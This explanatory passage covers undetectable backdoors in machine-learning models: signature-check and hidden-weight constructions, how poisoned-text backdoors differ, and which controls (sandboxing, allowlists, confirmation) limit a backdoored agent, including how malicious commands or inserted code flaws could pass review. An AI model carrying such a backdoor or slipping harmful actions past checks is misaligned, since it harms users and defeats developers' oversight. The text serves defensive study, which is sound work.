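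### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Some backdoors are undetectable in principle, if certain cryptographic assumptions hold. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022).

Their more general construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with a public key. The attacker adds a signature check to an ordinary classifier. If one part of the input is a valid signature for the rest, the classifier gives the attacker's chosen answer. Otherwise it behaves as before. A tester who can only send inputs would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the original and modified classifiers differ, and the proof assumes that forging signatures is infeasible.

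Someone who can read the weights might notice the signature check. For certain simple networks whose first layer is made of random numbers, Goldwasser and colleagues also hid the backdoor from people with full access to the weights and training data. The attacker draws the random numbers from a special distribution that looks like ordinary noise to anyone without a secret key. Telling the two apart would require solving continuous learning with errors, a problem that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve.

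These results rule out a test that catches every possible backdoor, but they don't show that backdoors from poisoned text are undetectable. In both constructions, the attacker designs part of the model. Someone who plants web pages controls only some of the training text, and ordinary training determines how the model stores the backdoor. Backdoors that researchers have made by poisoning often respond to approximate triggers, reveal memorised examples or visibly change the activations. A backdoor that uses a signature check need not do any of these. The theorem is more relevant to a published checkpoint, whose author can edit the weights directly.

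### Limiting what a backdoored agent can do

An agent with a hidden backdoor can damage a computer only by acting, so Hu and colleagues recommend controls on its actions, which don't require knowing the trigger. They suggest giving the agent only the permissions its task requires, running it in a sandbox (an environment isolated from the rest of the computer), and screening commands with a classifier before they run. They also recommend allowing only approved operations or asking a person to confirm risky ones.

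In their own attack, the command that downloads and runs the script uses two standard programs that many legitimate tasks need, so a list of approved programs would probably let it through. A list of approved web addresses would stop it, unless the attacker could put the script on an approved site.

Confirmation is less reliable because the command looks normal in a request to set up software. At the largest model's success rate of 50.9% per attempt, 1,000 requests containing the trigger would produce about 509 malicious commands. If users rejected 90% of these, they would still approve about 51. But if even a few of the users who rejected the other 458 reported the strange address, the developer could discover a backdoor that every earlier check had missed.

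Limiting a model's permissions helps less when the harmful output is the work the user asked for. A coding agent needs permission to edit code, so it can insert a security flaw without doing anything unusual. Reviewers and code-analysis tools have to find the flaw before anyone uses the code. A chatbot that has learned a false claim about a medicine can repeat it without any permissions.
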